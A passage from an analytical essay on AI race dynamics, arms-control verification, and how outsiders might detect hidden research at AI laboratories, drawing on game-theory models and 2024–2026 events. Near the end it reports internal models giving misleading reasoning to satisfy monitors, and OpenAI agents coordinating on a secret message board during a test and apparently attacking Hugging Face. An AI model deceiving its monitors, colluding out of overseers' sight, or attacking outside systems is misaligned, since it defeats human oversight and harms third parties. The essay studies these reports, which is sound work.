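- If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, all the teams choose the same safety level.
- If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut safety and strong teams take more care. A reckless winner is then possible only when every team is weak.
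- If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A strong leader with a strong rival just behind it takes large risks.

For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | e = 1, μ = 2 | e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

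Ignorance is safest in both columns. Public knowledge is less safe than private knowledge in the first column but safer in the second, where enmity is low and capability matters less than risk-taking. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI developers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, because they knew their own resources but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would succeed. This is less plausible now that laboratories compare their models on the same tests.

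### How much a small lead is worth

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of this set-up, with two states as the racers, but allow for luck. A state whose score is ahead by some lead wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)).

The number m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows without limit the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the higher-scoring competitor always wins.

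The effect of m is easiest to see with two states that know they are equally capable. If one of them trims its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Winning is worth e × s more to it than losing, so it gains mεes/4. It also loses ε/2, because it would have won half the time anyway and now runs a slightly higher risk of disaster when it does. Gain and loss balance at s = 2/(me), and if that is above 1 both states choose complete safety. With e = 0.9:

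| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Safety level of two equal states | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 5 | 62% | 0.44 | 56% |
| 10 | 73% | 0.22 | 78% |
| 20 | 88% | 0.11 | 89% |

States that learn they are evenly matched therefore take fewer precautions, especially in a decisive race. But disclosure may also show that one state is far ahead. The leader can then take precautions without losing its lead, and the laggard has little reason to take risks. Without disclosure, a state that knows it is weak takes risks in case its rival is weak too.

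Which effect is larger depends on m. In the paper's main numerical case, with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, private knowledge is riskier than public knowledge when m is below 6, and public knowledge is riskier when m is above 6. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. If the higher score always wins, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give both cases the same risk at these values, about 49%, compared with 20% if nobody knows anything.

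The two papers agree that enmity makes a race more dangerous and that a race is safer if the racers do not know even their own strength. They disagree about how widely disclosure does harm. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the danger grows as teams learn more, although their own results include exceptions at low enmity. In a plain summary of their work, Emery-Xu and colleagues write that disclosure does harm only in a highly decisive race, and they warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

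They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. When the loser's precautions matter too, each state benefits less from its own caution, so it takes less care and the overall risk rises. This version fits AI better, since a laboratory in third place can still release a dangerous model.

### Missiles, satellites and bombs

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four cases from the Cold War.

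| | Rivals close together | Rivals far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities private | South Africa's nuclear weapons: low risk | Long-range missiles: high risk |
| Capabilities public | Space race: high risk | Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The missile case is the most instructive for AI. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. The United States built missiles quickly to catch up. In 1961, when it had 40, it learned that the Soviet Union had 4. On this reading, an honest Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race.

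The evidence for that is mixed. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after learning that it was ahead. The cases are also better evidence of how fast states built weapons than of how carefully they built them, and the model is about care. The American fear of a German atomic bomb may be a better example of harm from secrecy. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

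A pessimist about reciprocity can accept all of this but object that it concerns the wrong kind of information. The models describe what racers know about each other's capability and include no agreement that anyone could break. A party to a pacing agreement needs to know whether its partner has complied. Armstrong and colleagues concede in a footnote that secrecy can get in the way of trust when the teams need an agreement. The two kinds of information can sometimes be separated. For example, an embedded evaluator could report that a laboratory has kept its promise without revealing how advanced its AI systems are.

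The pessimist can also doubt that secrecy would calm AI laboratories. Their released models already show that several of them are close together. They can still hide their unreleased work, and a laboratory that cannot see its rival's best model may overestimate it, as the US Air Force overestimated the Soviet missile force. Laboratories also choose what to reveal, whereas both papers take the state of knowledge as given. A laboratory might exaggerate its lead to discourage a rival, or play it down so that the rival relaxes.

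Much then depends on how decisive the AI race is. If customers can switch between similar models and a follower can catch up within months, m is low and openness about capability does little harm. If the first laboratory to automate its own research would gain a permanent lead, m is high, and telling close rivals how close they are could be dangerous. Laboratories act on their beliefs about m, so executives who wrongly think that a small lead will decide the race will cut corners even when m is low.

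How a laboratory reacts to learning that it is far behind also matters. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model, predicts that a laggard will wait until it catches up before using a risky technology if the laggard is not very capable or the rivals are only moderately hostile. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a larger gap makes a race between bitter enemies more dangerous. Evidence of a large gap may therefore reassure competing companies more than hostile states.

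### The price of being inspected

Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states keep spending on weapons when an agreement could spare both sides the cost. They attribute this mainly to the difficulty of monitoring, which must reveal enough about a state's weapons to assure others that it is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. They find this problem in great-power rivalry between the world wars, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War.

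An inspector who counts missiles in their silos also learns where the silos are, which could help an attacker target them. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, a summary of a seminar by Vaynman, says more generally that information gathered to monitor an agreement can expose other capabilities or targets. In 1999, for example, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the work of United Nations inspectors in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services.

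A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence of cheating, because an honest state may also have a lot to lose from inspection. An AI laboratory could lose its training methods. In the earlier monthly example, a pacing agreement with a 2% false-alarm rate was worth 1.45 a month more to each laboratory than the agreement's collapse. A laboratory would reject inspections that leaked secrets worth more than that, and smaller leaks would still make the agreement less valuable and cheating more tempting.

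Some technologies make this problem worse. Almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that whether this prevents arms control depends on how it affects the information an agreement needs. The paper looks at how easily an inspector can tell military from civilian uses, and at how deeply the technology is built into the armed forces and the civilian economy. If the uses look alike, inspectors need closer access to detect a violation. If the technology is widespread in both, that access exposes a lot of other information. Where both conditions hold, Vaynman and Volpe find a "dead zone" in which cooperation is unlikely.

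AI seems hard to inspect without revealing commercial information. A data centre can use the same chips and much of the same code to train a programming assistant and a model that breaks into networks, and sometimes one model does both. An inspector would have to look closely at the data and the tests to tell which one a laboratory was building, and would learn a good deal about its commercial products. An agreement that covers only the amount of computing in a training run avoids some of this problem, because the inspector doesn't need to know what the model is for.

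None of this shows that rivals can do without monitoring. Coe and Vaynman find that when states cannot agree on inspection, they usually reach no agreement at all, as a pessimist would expect. The more hopeful view depends on there being bargains that the parties would keep without inspectors.

### A bargain that the laggard can enforce

In *The IAEA Solution*, a paper marked as preliminary, Stafford and Trager (2022) model two states that can do research in each of an unlimited series of periods. One state starts ahead. A state that does research pays for it and has some chance of making a discovery. Each discovery brings everyday benefits, and any of them may be the decisive one, which Stafford and Trager call transformative AI. The first state to reach it gains a lasting benefit, and its rival suffers a lasting loss. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both states.

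Under the bargain, the laggard stays out of this line of research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them never changes. The leader keeps the decisive discovery for itself. If either side breaks the bargain, both go back to acting in their own interest, which usually means racing.

The leader gets a guaranteed victory and avoids the accidents that the laggard's research would have caused. The laggard gives up its chance of winning, but it receives a steady supply of tested discoveries without paying for research. Because the laggard stays the same distance behind, its threat to start racing again is as strong after ten years as at the start, and this threat makes the leader keep to the deal.

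Money often cannot replace sharing. If the leader pays the laggard to stay out and shares nothing, the gap widens until the laggard could no longer catch up, and the leader would then stop paying. The laggard foresees this and plans to resume racing shortly before that point. The leader foresees that in turn and plans to stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning repeats back to the first day, so the bargain never begins. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard can take it and race anyway. Stafford and Trager do find cases in which regular payments work, such as when discoveries come slowly enough that the leader would keep paying for a very long time.

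The size of the gap matters to both sides. In one of their examples, a state that does research has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, and a tenth of discoveries are decisive. A leader working alone would therefore need 25 periods on average to make a decisive discovery.

| Laggard's distance behind | Laggard | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Prefers to race | Would share | Race |
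| 2 discoveries | Would stay out | Would share | Bargain |
| 3 or more | Would stay out | Prefers not to share | Race |

A laggard that is very close to the leader has too good a chance of winning to give up the race, and one that is far behind poses too little threat for the leader to share with it. Surprisingly, high stakes encourage sharing. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 per period, the leader no longer feared the race enough to share, no matter how far behind the laggard was.

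When the everyday benefits of discoveries are small, a laggard that is far enough behind stays out, sometimes without receiving anything. When they are moderately large, the bargain works only if the gap falls in a middle range. When they are very large, the bargain fails whatever the gap.

### What happens if one side cannot check

Stafford and Trager then remove the monitoring from one side at a time. In the first variant, the laggard can do research in secret, and the leader finds out only if the research causes an accident or the laggard starts using the results openly. For some parameter values the laggard would cheat, and the leader, expecting this, never agrees to share. For others the laggard does not want to cheat, because it is getting discoveries for free and either the decisive discovery is probably a long way off or accidents are likely or severe. In terms of the monthly example,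 the laggard's gain from cheating is zero or less, so the leader does not need to be able to detect cheating.

In the other variant, the laggard cannot see whether the leader has discovered anything, so the leader hands over one discovery at each of a series of fixed dates. This also sustains cooperation for some parameter values, but an honest leader with bad luck may have nothing new to hand over when a date comes. The laggard cannot tell bad luck from cheating, so the bargain ends because of another kind of false alarm.

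These results are encouraging, but in each variant one side can still see what the other does. If two AI laboratories both hid their work, neither could see what the other was doing, and the paper does not solve that case.

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first proposed only to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. States without nuclear weapons objected, and some of them could have built a bomb within a decade. The final treaty promised the states without nuclear weapons access to civilian nuclear technology. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although around 40 could build them.

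Historians dispute how far the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was a trade. Stafford and Trager cite studies suggesting that civilian nuclear assistance makes a state more likely to seek weapons, though one of them also finds that joining the treaty makes a state less likely to start a weapons programme. The treaty is also a poor example of a bargain without verification, because states that gave up nuclear weapons had to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, did not stop the Soviet programme.

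The pessimist's main reply is that AI laboratories do not fit the assumptions:

- There has to be a stable leader with the right lead. Several laboratories are close together and sometimes overtake one another, and one that expects to be ahead next year will not agree to stay behind.
- The leader must have something to share that does not bring the laggard much closer to the forbidden research. In AI, a method that improves a harmless model often improves a dangerous one too.
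- The decisive discovery must usually be far away. A laboratory that expects it within two years has much more to gain from secret work.
- The laggard must be able to start again. In the model knowledge never decays, but a laboratory that stopped its most advanced research would probably lose the people who could resume it.

Companies also face a legal problem, since competition authorities may treat an agreement between rivals to stay out of each other's fields as an illegal division of the market. The bargain looks more practical between a leading state and one that is clearly behind than between leading companies.

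### Restraint and sharing that need no enforcement

Sometimes a party would hold back or share regardless of what its rival did. In the RAND model of two racing countries, suppose that finishing first is worth 10, finishing second is worth 2, and the slower country has a 20% chance of finishing first. A country then gains 2.4 by accelerating while its rival stays slow. If the added danger from accelerating would lose the country more than 2.4, it stays slow when its rival does, even if nobody is watching. This holds only if both countries believe the danger is that large. A government that expects to lose only 1 will accelerate, and its rival cannot see which figure it believes.

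The economics of science has a similar result for sharing. Remco Heesen, a philosopher of science, argued in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* (2017) that scientists who care only about credit will in many cases publish their intermediate results without any enforcement. To see why, suppose two laboratories are working on a problem with two steps, and whoever publishes a step first gets the credit for it, c1 for the first step and c2 for the second. One laboratory has just finished the first step. Its rival publishes each step as soon as it finishes it. The laboratory has a probability r of finishing its next step before the rival finishes its own next step.

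If the laboratory publishes, it gets c1 now and has a chance r of getting c2, which is worth c1 + r × c2. If it hides the first step, it has a chance r of finishing the second before its rival finishes the first, and then it gets all the credit. Otherwise the rival publishes the first step and takes c1, and the two race for c2. Hiding is therefore worth r(c1 + c2) + (1 − r) × r × c2. Comparing the two, publishing is at least as good if

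c1 ≥ r × c2.

Two equally fast laboratories will both publish if the first step earns at least half as much as the second. A laboratory with an 80% chance of winning will publish only if the first step earns at least 80% as much, so the strongest laboratory is the first to stop publishing as the first step's relative reward falls.

Sharing breaks down when the final prize is much larger than the credit for the steps towards it. University researchers may still have enough reason to share, because publishing a partial result helps their careers. A company that publishes a training method gains some prestige and finds it easier to recruit, but the product it could build with the method may be worth billions. The formula predicts that companies will stop publishing such methods as AI becomes more profitable, even if they have no agreement to do so and no concern for safety.

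The economist Jeremy Stein described another case in 2008, in which competitors may keep exchanging ideas honestly if each needs to hear the other's idea before it can have its next one, because a competitor that keeps quiet gets no reply to build on. The exchange stops once one of them can make progress alone, as a large AI laboratory usually can.

Safety findings are the most likely to be shared without enforcement. A better test for deceptive behaviour may add little to a product's sales, and a laboratory benefits if its rivals use the test and avoid an accident that would damage the whole industry. But some safety methods also make models more useful, which raises the value of keeping them secret. Partners may most need to hear the findings that embarrass a laboratory, but these are even harder to share, because publishing them brings blame where the formula assumes credit. If that makes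 c1 negative, the condition fails however small the final prize is.

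## Whether a jump in capability reveals hidden research

A laboratory that withholds a training method can still use it to build products. If a new model is much better than outsiders expected, they may suspect that the laboratory has found something it has not published. They can test this suspicion by predicting how capable the model should be, given the laboratory's computing power and published methods. If the model exceeds the prediction, that is a possible sign of hidden research.

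Researchers often measure progress in effective computing power, which is the amount of computing a laboratory would need to get the same result with older methods. Suppose that a laboratory's computing power grows by a factor C in a year, and that known methods make each unit of computing A times as productive. Outsiders then expect effective computing power to grow by C × A. If the new model's scores imply growth of G, the unexplained factor is

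G / (C × A).

It should be near 1 for a laboratory that uses only known methods, and near 2 for one with a secret method that halves the cost of training. Outsiders have to estimate all three figures.

### OpenAI's o1

A jump in capability pointed to hidden research in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capabilities index. The best score on that index rose by about 4 points in the 15 months from GPT-4 in March 2023 to June 2024. At the same pace, the next three months would have added less than 1 point, but o1-preview added about 6. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o, solved about 9% of the problems from a mathematics competition for American school students at the first attempt, while o1-preview solved about 45%. Three months is too short for growth in computing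 power to explain such a rise, so an outsider who knew only the scores could have inferred a new method.

Outsiders knew that OpenAI was working on reasoning ten months before the jump. In November 2023 Reuters reported on a project called Q*, which had solved school-level mathematics problems and excited some of the staff. In July 2024 Reuters described internal plans for the same work, now called Strawberry. A source compared the method with one that Stanford researchers had published in 2022, in which a model trains on its own successful reasoning. The leaks revealed the subject and roughly the kind of method, and the jump showed how well it worked.

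When OpenAI released the model, it explained in general terms that it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for success, and that scores kept rising with more training and more time to think. It did not publish the training recipe. It also showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. Its stated reasons for hiding the full reasoning included competitive advantage, a better experience for users, and the wish to monitor the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

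Many researchers guessed wrongly about how OpenAI had made o1-preview. Some thought the model searched through a tree of possible next steps, and others thought OpenAI had trained a second model to grade each step, as it had in a 2023 paper. On 20 January 2025, just over four months after o1-preview came out, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model, DeepSeek-R1, with its weights and a paper on the method. An experimental version had learned from little more than a reward for correct final answers, and its score on the competition problems rose from about 16% to 71% during training. DeepSeek had tried both tree search and step-by-step grading without success.

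DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning for mathematics since at least early 2024, so it may have learned from o1 only that the approach would work on a large scale. A public equivalent of Google's secret quantum circuits also appeared within months of their announcement.

The jump would have been a late signal for anyone monitoring an agreement, because outsiders saw it only on the day OpenAI chose to release the model, when the company was describing the method anyway. A laboratory breaking a pacing agreement could have kept the model for its own staff.

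A second surprise, in July 2025, was harder to interpret. An unreleased OpenAI model solved five of the six problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, prediction markets had put the chance of an AI winning gold in 2025 at under 20%, though on slightly stricter criteria. OpenAI did not disclose how the model differed from earlier ones. The surprise reflected unpublished work, but Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. Forecasters had underestimated the whole field, so it would have been wrong to conclude that a single laboratory had a secret.

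### How large a secret has to be

Outsiders would probably miss a smaller secret, because nobody knows A with any precision. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting text had halved about every eight months since 2012, a gain of nearly 3 times a year. Their data were consistent with anything from about 1.8 to 5.3 times. Amodei put the figure at about 4 in January 2025. Estimates based on how few resources newer models need to match the scores of older ones are higher, reaching 16 times a year or more.

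These estimates partly measure different things. Matching an old result with less compute is easier than setting a new record, because a laboratory can train a small model on the output of a larger one. Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that some of the most important methods save a lot of compute only at large scale. If so, part of the gain that researchers credit to better methods comes from using more compute, and outsiders cannot estimate C and A separately.

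If computing power grows fivefold in a year, effective computing power should grow between 15-fold and 80-fold. A secret method that doubles efficiency raises that range to between 30-fold and 160-fold. A laboratory whose models imply 50-fold growth may or may not have such a method, because 50 falls within both ranges.

Suppose that growth factors from 15 to 80 cover 90% of laboratories that use only known methods, and that the logarithm of the growth factor follows a bell curve. If outsiders raise an alarm whenever the growth factor exceeds 80, they will wrongly accuse such a laboratory in 5% of years.

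| Secret gain in efficiency | Chance of an alarm in the year the laboratory releases a model with it |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 39% |
| 4 times | 86% |
| 5.3 times | 95% |
| 10 times | more than 99% |

With the payoffs from the earlier monthly example, a yearly check with a 5% false-alarm rate must catch 95% of violations to support a pacing agreement. The test would do that only for secrets worth a factor of 5.3 or more. A method that halved the cost of training would be extremely valuable, but the test would usually miss it.

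The cheaper method of training a model to break into networks would barely affect a general index of capabilities because it applies to only one skill, even though its tenfold saving looks large enough to detect. Outsiders would need a separate prediction for network intrusion, based on fewer tests.

A cheating laboratory can also release its gains slowly. If it has a fourfold gain but uses only a twofold gain in its first model, the chance of an alarm that year falls from 86% to 39%. Its staff can use the full gain in the meantime.

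If researchers could halve the spread of the prediction on the logarithmic scale, they would detect a secret doubling 86% of the time at the same false-alarm rate. Outsiders can also compare a laboratory with its own past, which removes any error that is the same every year. But they would still need to know the laboratory's computing power, and a twofold error in that estimate would look exactly like a secret doubling.

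### Scores and the software around the model

Measuring G is difficult too. ARC-AGI-3 is a test made of small games whose rules the player has to work out. A model takes the test through a harness, software that shows it the game and carries out its moves. On the same day in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that OpenAI had designed. The programmer Simon Willison notes that the higher-scoring run was also cheaper, at $19,000 against $26,000. OpenAI's harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, so the model can build on earlier work.

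If an outsider had predicted 60%, the first score would not exceed the prediction, but the second would far exceed it. Using the same harness makes scores comparable, but it can understate the ability of a model built to work with different software. A released model may also be weaker than the one the public first heard about. The Decoder reports that the final version of OpenAI's o3 did worse on an earlier ARC-AGI test than a preview version had.

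METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counted discoveries in its note *How much has discovery accelerated?* to look for changes of pace around January 2026. The encryption library OpenSSL disclosed 6 security vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026, and many other software projects show a similar rise. Mathematics has probably sped up too. But METR found no clear acceleration in seven long-running efforts to improve algorithms, such as a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

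METR calls this a puzzle. In January 2026 Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported beating the best known result on all five optimization problems they tried, using a simple model and little computing power. AI companies have also announced savings in their own systems. Google DeepMind, for example, said AlphaEvolve had cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. One explanation is that laboratories are finding better algorithms and not disclosing them. If so, the clue to hidden research would be missing progress, as missing papers were for Flerov.

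The note lists other explanations, including that people have spent more on finding vulnerabilities, that AI may be worse at improving algorithms, and that the data are poor. AI agents collected them, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain. Anthropic says it limits how much its public model Fable 5 helps with building frontier language models, which could slow public progress on algorithms even if Anthropic had discovered nothing in private.

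### OpenAI's own measurements

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, with measurements of its models since GPT-3.5. Laboratories usually guard such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The figures concern pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of text.

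Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. Suppose the model gave the three tokens that came next probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%. The natural logarithms of these probabilities, with the minus signs removed, are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30. Their average, 1.03, is the log-perplexity. Perplexity is e to the power 1.03, or 2.8, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

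| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Model | What OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | Recent models | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | Not named | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Future models | Unknown, but Pachocki expects further major abilities |

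The second column assumes natural logarithms, the usual convention.

On OpenAI's chart, as thezvi observes, GPT-5.2 differs little from GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. In those years, however, outsiders saw o1 appear and scores on reasoning tests rise enormously. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning at length makes models far more capable without lowering perplexity. An inspector who tracked only perplexity would have missed the clearest capability jump on record.

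The chart shows rapid improvement in 2026. Pachocki attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a smaller extent to AI doing some of the research. Outsiders knew that the models were improving, but they could not have worked out from test scores how much each cause contributed. The public also learned late about the change at 0.76, after OpenAI's staff had watched solutions to problems they had long thought about arrive one after another in an internal chat thread.

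Even with these figures, outsiders can't easily calculate how much of the improvement came from new methods. No model can predict text perfectly, so log-perplexity has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. Suppose the distance to the floor shrinks in proportion to computing power raised to the power −0.15, close to what Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found for language models in 2022. If the floor is 0.5, an improvement from 0.80 to 0.76 is equivalent to using 2.6 times as much computing power. If the floor is 0.7, the same improvement is equivalent to using 30 times as much, so an outsider could interpret it as either a secret breakthrough or an ordinary year's progress.

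The figures also come from one company, which measured them on its own code, and no outsider has checked them. Models divide text into tokens in different ways, and OpenAI changed its method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new method yields 10% fewer tokens for the same text, a model that predicts the whole text equally well goes from a log-perplexity of 0.80 per token to 0.89. It is unclear whether the chart corrects for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement, which thezvi thought possible but unlikely.

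Microsoft soon showed that companies' models can be compared to some extent. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its model MAI-2 Base on the same data and reported 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft already divides text into tokens as OpenAI does. Its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said that other companies might have to report a score per byte of text, which does not depend on tokens, and would need different test data. Microsoft measured its own model, so readers still have to trust both companies' figures.

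### A limit based on perplexity

Pachocki wants laboratories to make a pacing agreement with limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not pass the first limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS notes that he did not set the first limit or a date.

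Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Ajeya Cotra of METR considered perplexity a natural measure for such limits and hoped other companies would publish theirs. Google DeepMind researchers objected that low perplexity does not prove a model accurate. A laboratory under such a limit could also still improve its models through reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did with o1. The limit would work only if the laboratory reported every model it trained, including the secret ones.

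Many people wanted to know why Anthropic did not publish similar figures. Nathan Calvin, a commentator whom thezvi quotes, suspected that they were in the unredacted version of a METR report on the company, though he had no private information. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public and was in a quiet period until 14 December. Publishing a new measure of its progress could have exposed it to lawsuits over why the figure was missing from its share prospectus. Securities law therefore gave the company a reason for silence unrelated to safety or to keeping ahead of rivals.

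### Models that stay inside the laboratory

If a lab never releases a model, outsiders see no jump in capability from it. In 2024 Anthropic promised a large model called Claude 3.5 Opus by the end of the year, then removed the date from its website. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* describes two explanations that circulated that December. Bloomberg had reported a delay and presented it as part of a wider disappointment with large models. The research firm SemiAnalysis said the model had performed well and that Anthropic was using it privately to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

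If SemiAnalysis was right, the unreleased model was a success, and Sonnet improved partly because of a model outsiders could not see. Anyone applying the excess-capability test would have attributed that improvement to a new method. Anthropic had a commercial reason to use the model this way, because output from its previous Opus model cost customers five times as much as output from Sonnet.

By 2026 Anthropic was announcing some of the models it held back. In April it gave Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at hacking, only to selected organisations. Anthropic's Logan Graham expected other companies to release comparable models within 6 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). In August Anthropic disclosed in a risk report another model, called Model 2, that it did not plan to release. Staff were using it heavily for programming and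 generating data.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's report as calling Model 2 a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks. Anthropic also said it was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability. A partner with full access to Anthropic's test results might therefore have missed part of the jump too.

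### 722 manuscripts

Outsiders can also learn about a hidden model from what it produces. In May 2026 OpenAI published a disproof of a well-known geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It later explained in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that it had found the disproof while testing an unreleased model. In September it said that an internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems in mathematics, but did not say which ones. Mathematicians complained that they could not check the claim without proofs.

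OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 6 October, in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and published the results it considered significant enough. If each group answers one problem, the model produced a publishable result for about 9% of them. That is only a rough guide to the model's ability, since OpenAI chose both the problems and which results to publish.

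How much computing the model used matters for the inference. OpenAI said that an average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most powerful public service. Nearly all the results came from a single agent working from a single prompt, while OpenAI's earlier solution of the Navier–Stokes problem had reportedly required a large group of agents and millions of dollars, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The October figures therefore suggest that the model itself was very capable. Outsiders could not have told from the Navier–Stokes result alone whether it came from a better model or a bigger budget.

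OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), a computer could check about 42% of the main results. OpenAI did not name the model or publish its prompts, so outsiders could check much of the mathematics but could not repeat the work.

The independent mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release have asked laboratories to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that the scientific community cannot use, according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026). They are concerned about how mathematicians understand and check new results. But if laboratories stopped this testing and kept training such models, outsiders would lose one of their best ways to see what those models can do.

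### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Volunteers checked it within a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several proof checkers accepted the argument.

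Almost nobody had expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis so soon. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, as saying that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035. Outsiders could reasonably conclude that Anthropic had a model much more capable than those it sold. The announcement did not say which version of Claude had done the work, and only later reports established that it was an internal one.

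The checks established that the theorem is true, but they could not show how Anthropic built the model, how much computing the proof took or how many attempts failed. Accounts of the human contribution also differ in emphasis. Alpöge wrote that he guided the research to a promising approach before Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. According to Anthropic's account, which METR quotes, an employee who is not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem and left the mathematical choices to it. If Claude needed little guidance, the proof is much stronger evidence of what else Claude could do alone.

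Anthropic's management had a say in when the public found out. Alpöge wrote that he had asked "Dario", apparently Amodei, whether he could announce the result, and that "there was a constraint to respect". The announcement came in the week of Anthropic's share offering. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge called the timing horrible and rejected a cynical reading of it. Whatever the constraint was, outsiders cannot tell from the announcement date when the model became capable of the proof.

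### Warnings from staff and accidents

Four days later Axios reported on employees' fears about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, the report described a debate over whether the companies should keep future frontier models for internal use only. If they do, tests of public models will reveal less and less about what the laboratories have, even if the employees who favour the change are right about safety.

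The report says that some internal models give misleading explanations of their reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. A laboratory that relies on such explanations may misjudge its models. It might then give partners an honest but incorrect account of the models' abilities.

Some capabilities become public because something goes wrong. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* says that Axios linked unreleased models to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. After OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigate on its premises for six days, Axios reported that the company's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret board while trying to do well on an internal test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

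## Whether patents, papers, hiring and computing capacity reveal hidden research

When a laboratory keeps its best model in-house, outsiders cannot see the jump in capability. The laboratory still has to hire researchers and rent chips, and some of its results may show up in patents or papers. Job advertisements and new data centres tend to appear before the research they support, while papers and patents come after it.

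### Patents

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for about 20 years. In return, the owner has to explain the invention well enough for a specialist to repeat it. An application can therefore show outsiders what a laboratory had found by the filing date and who found it.

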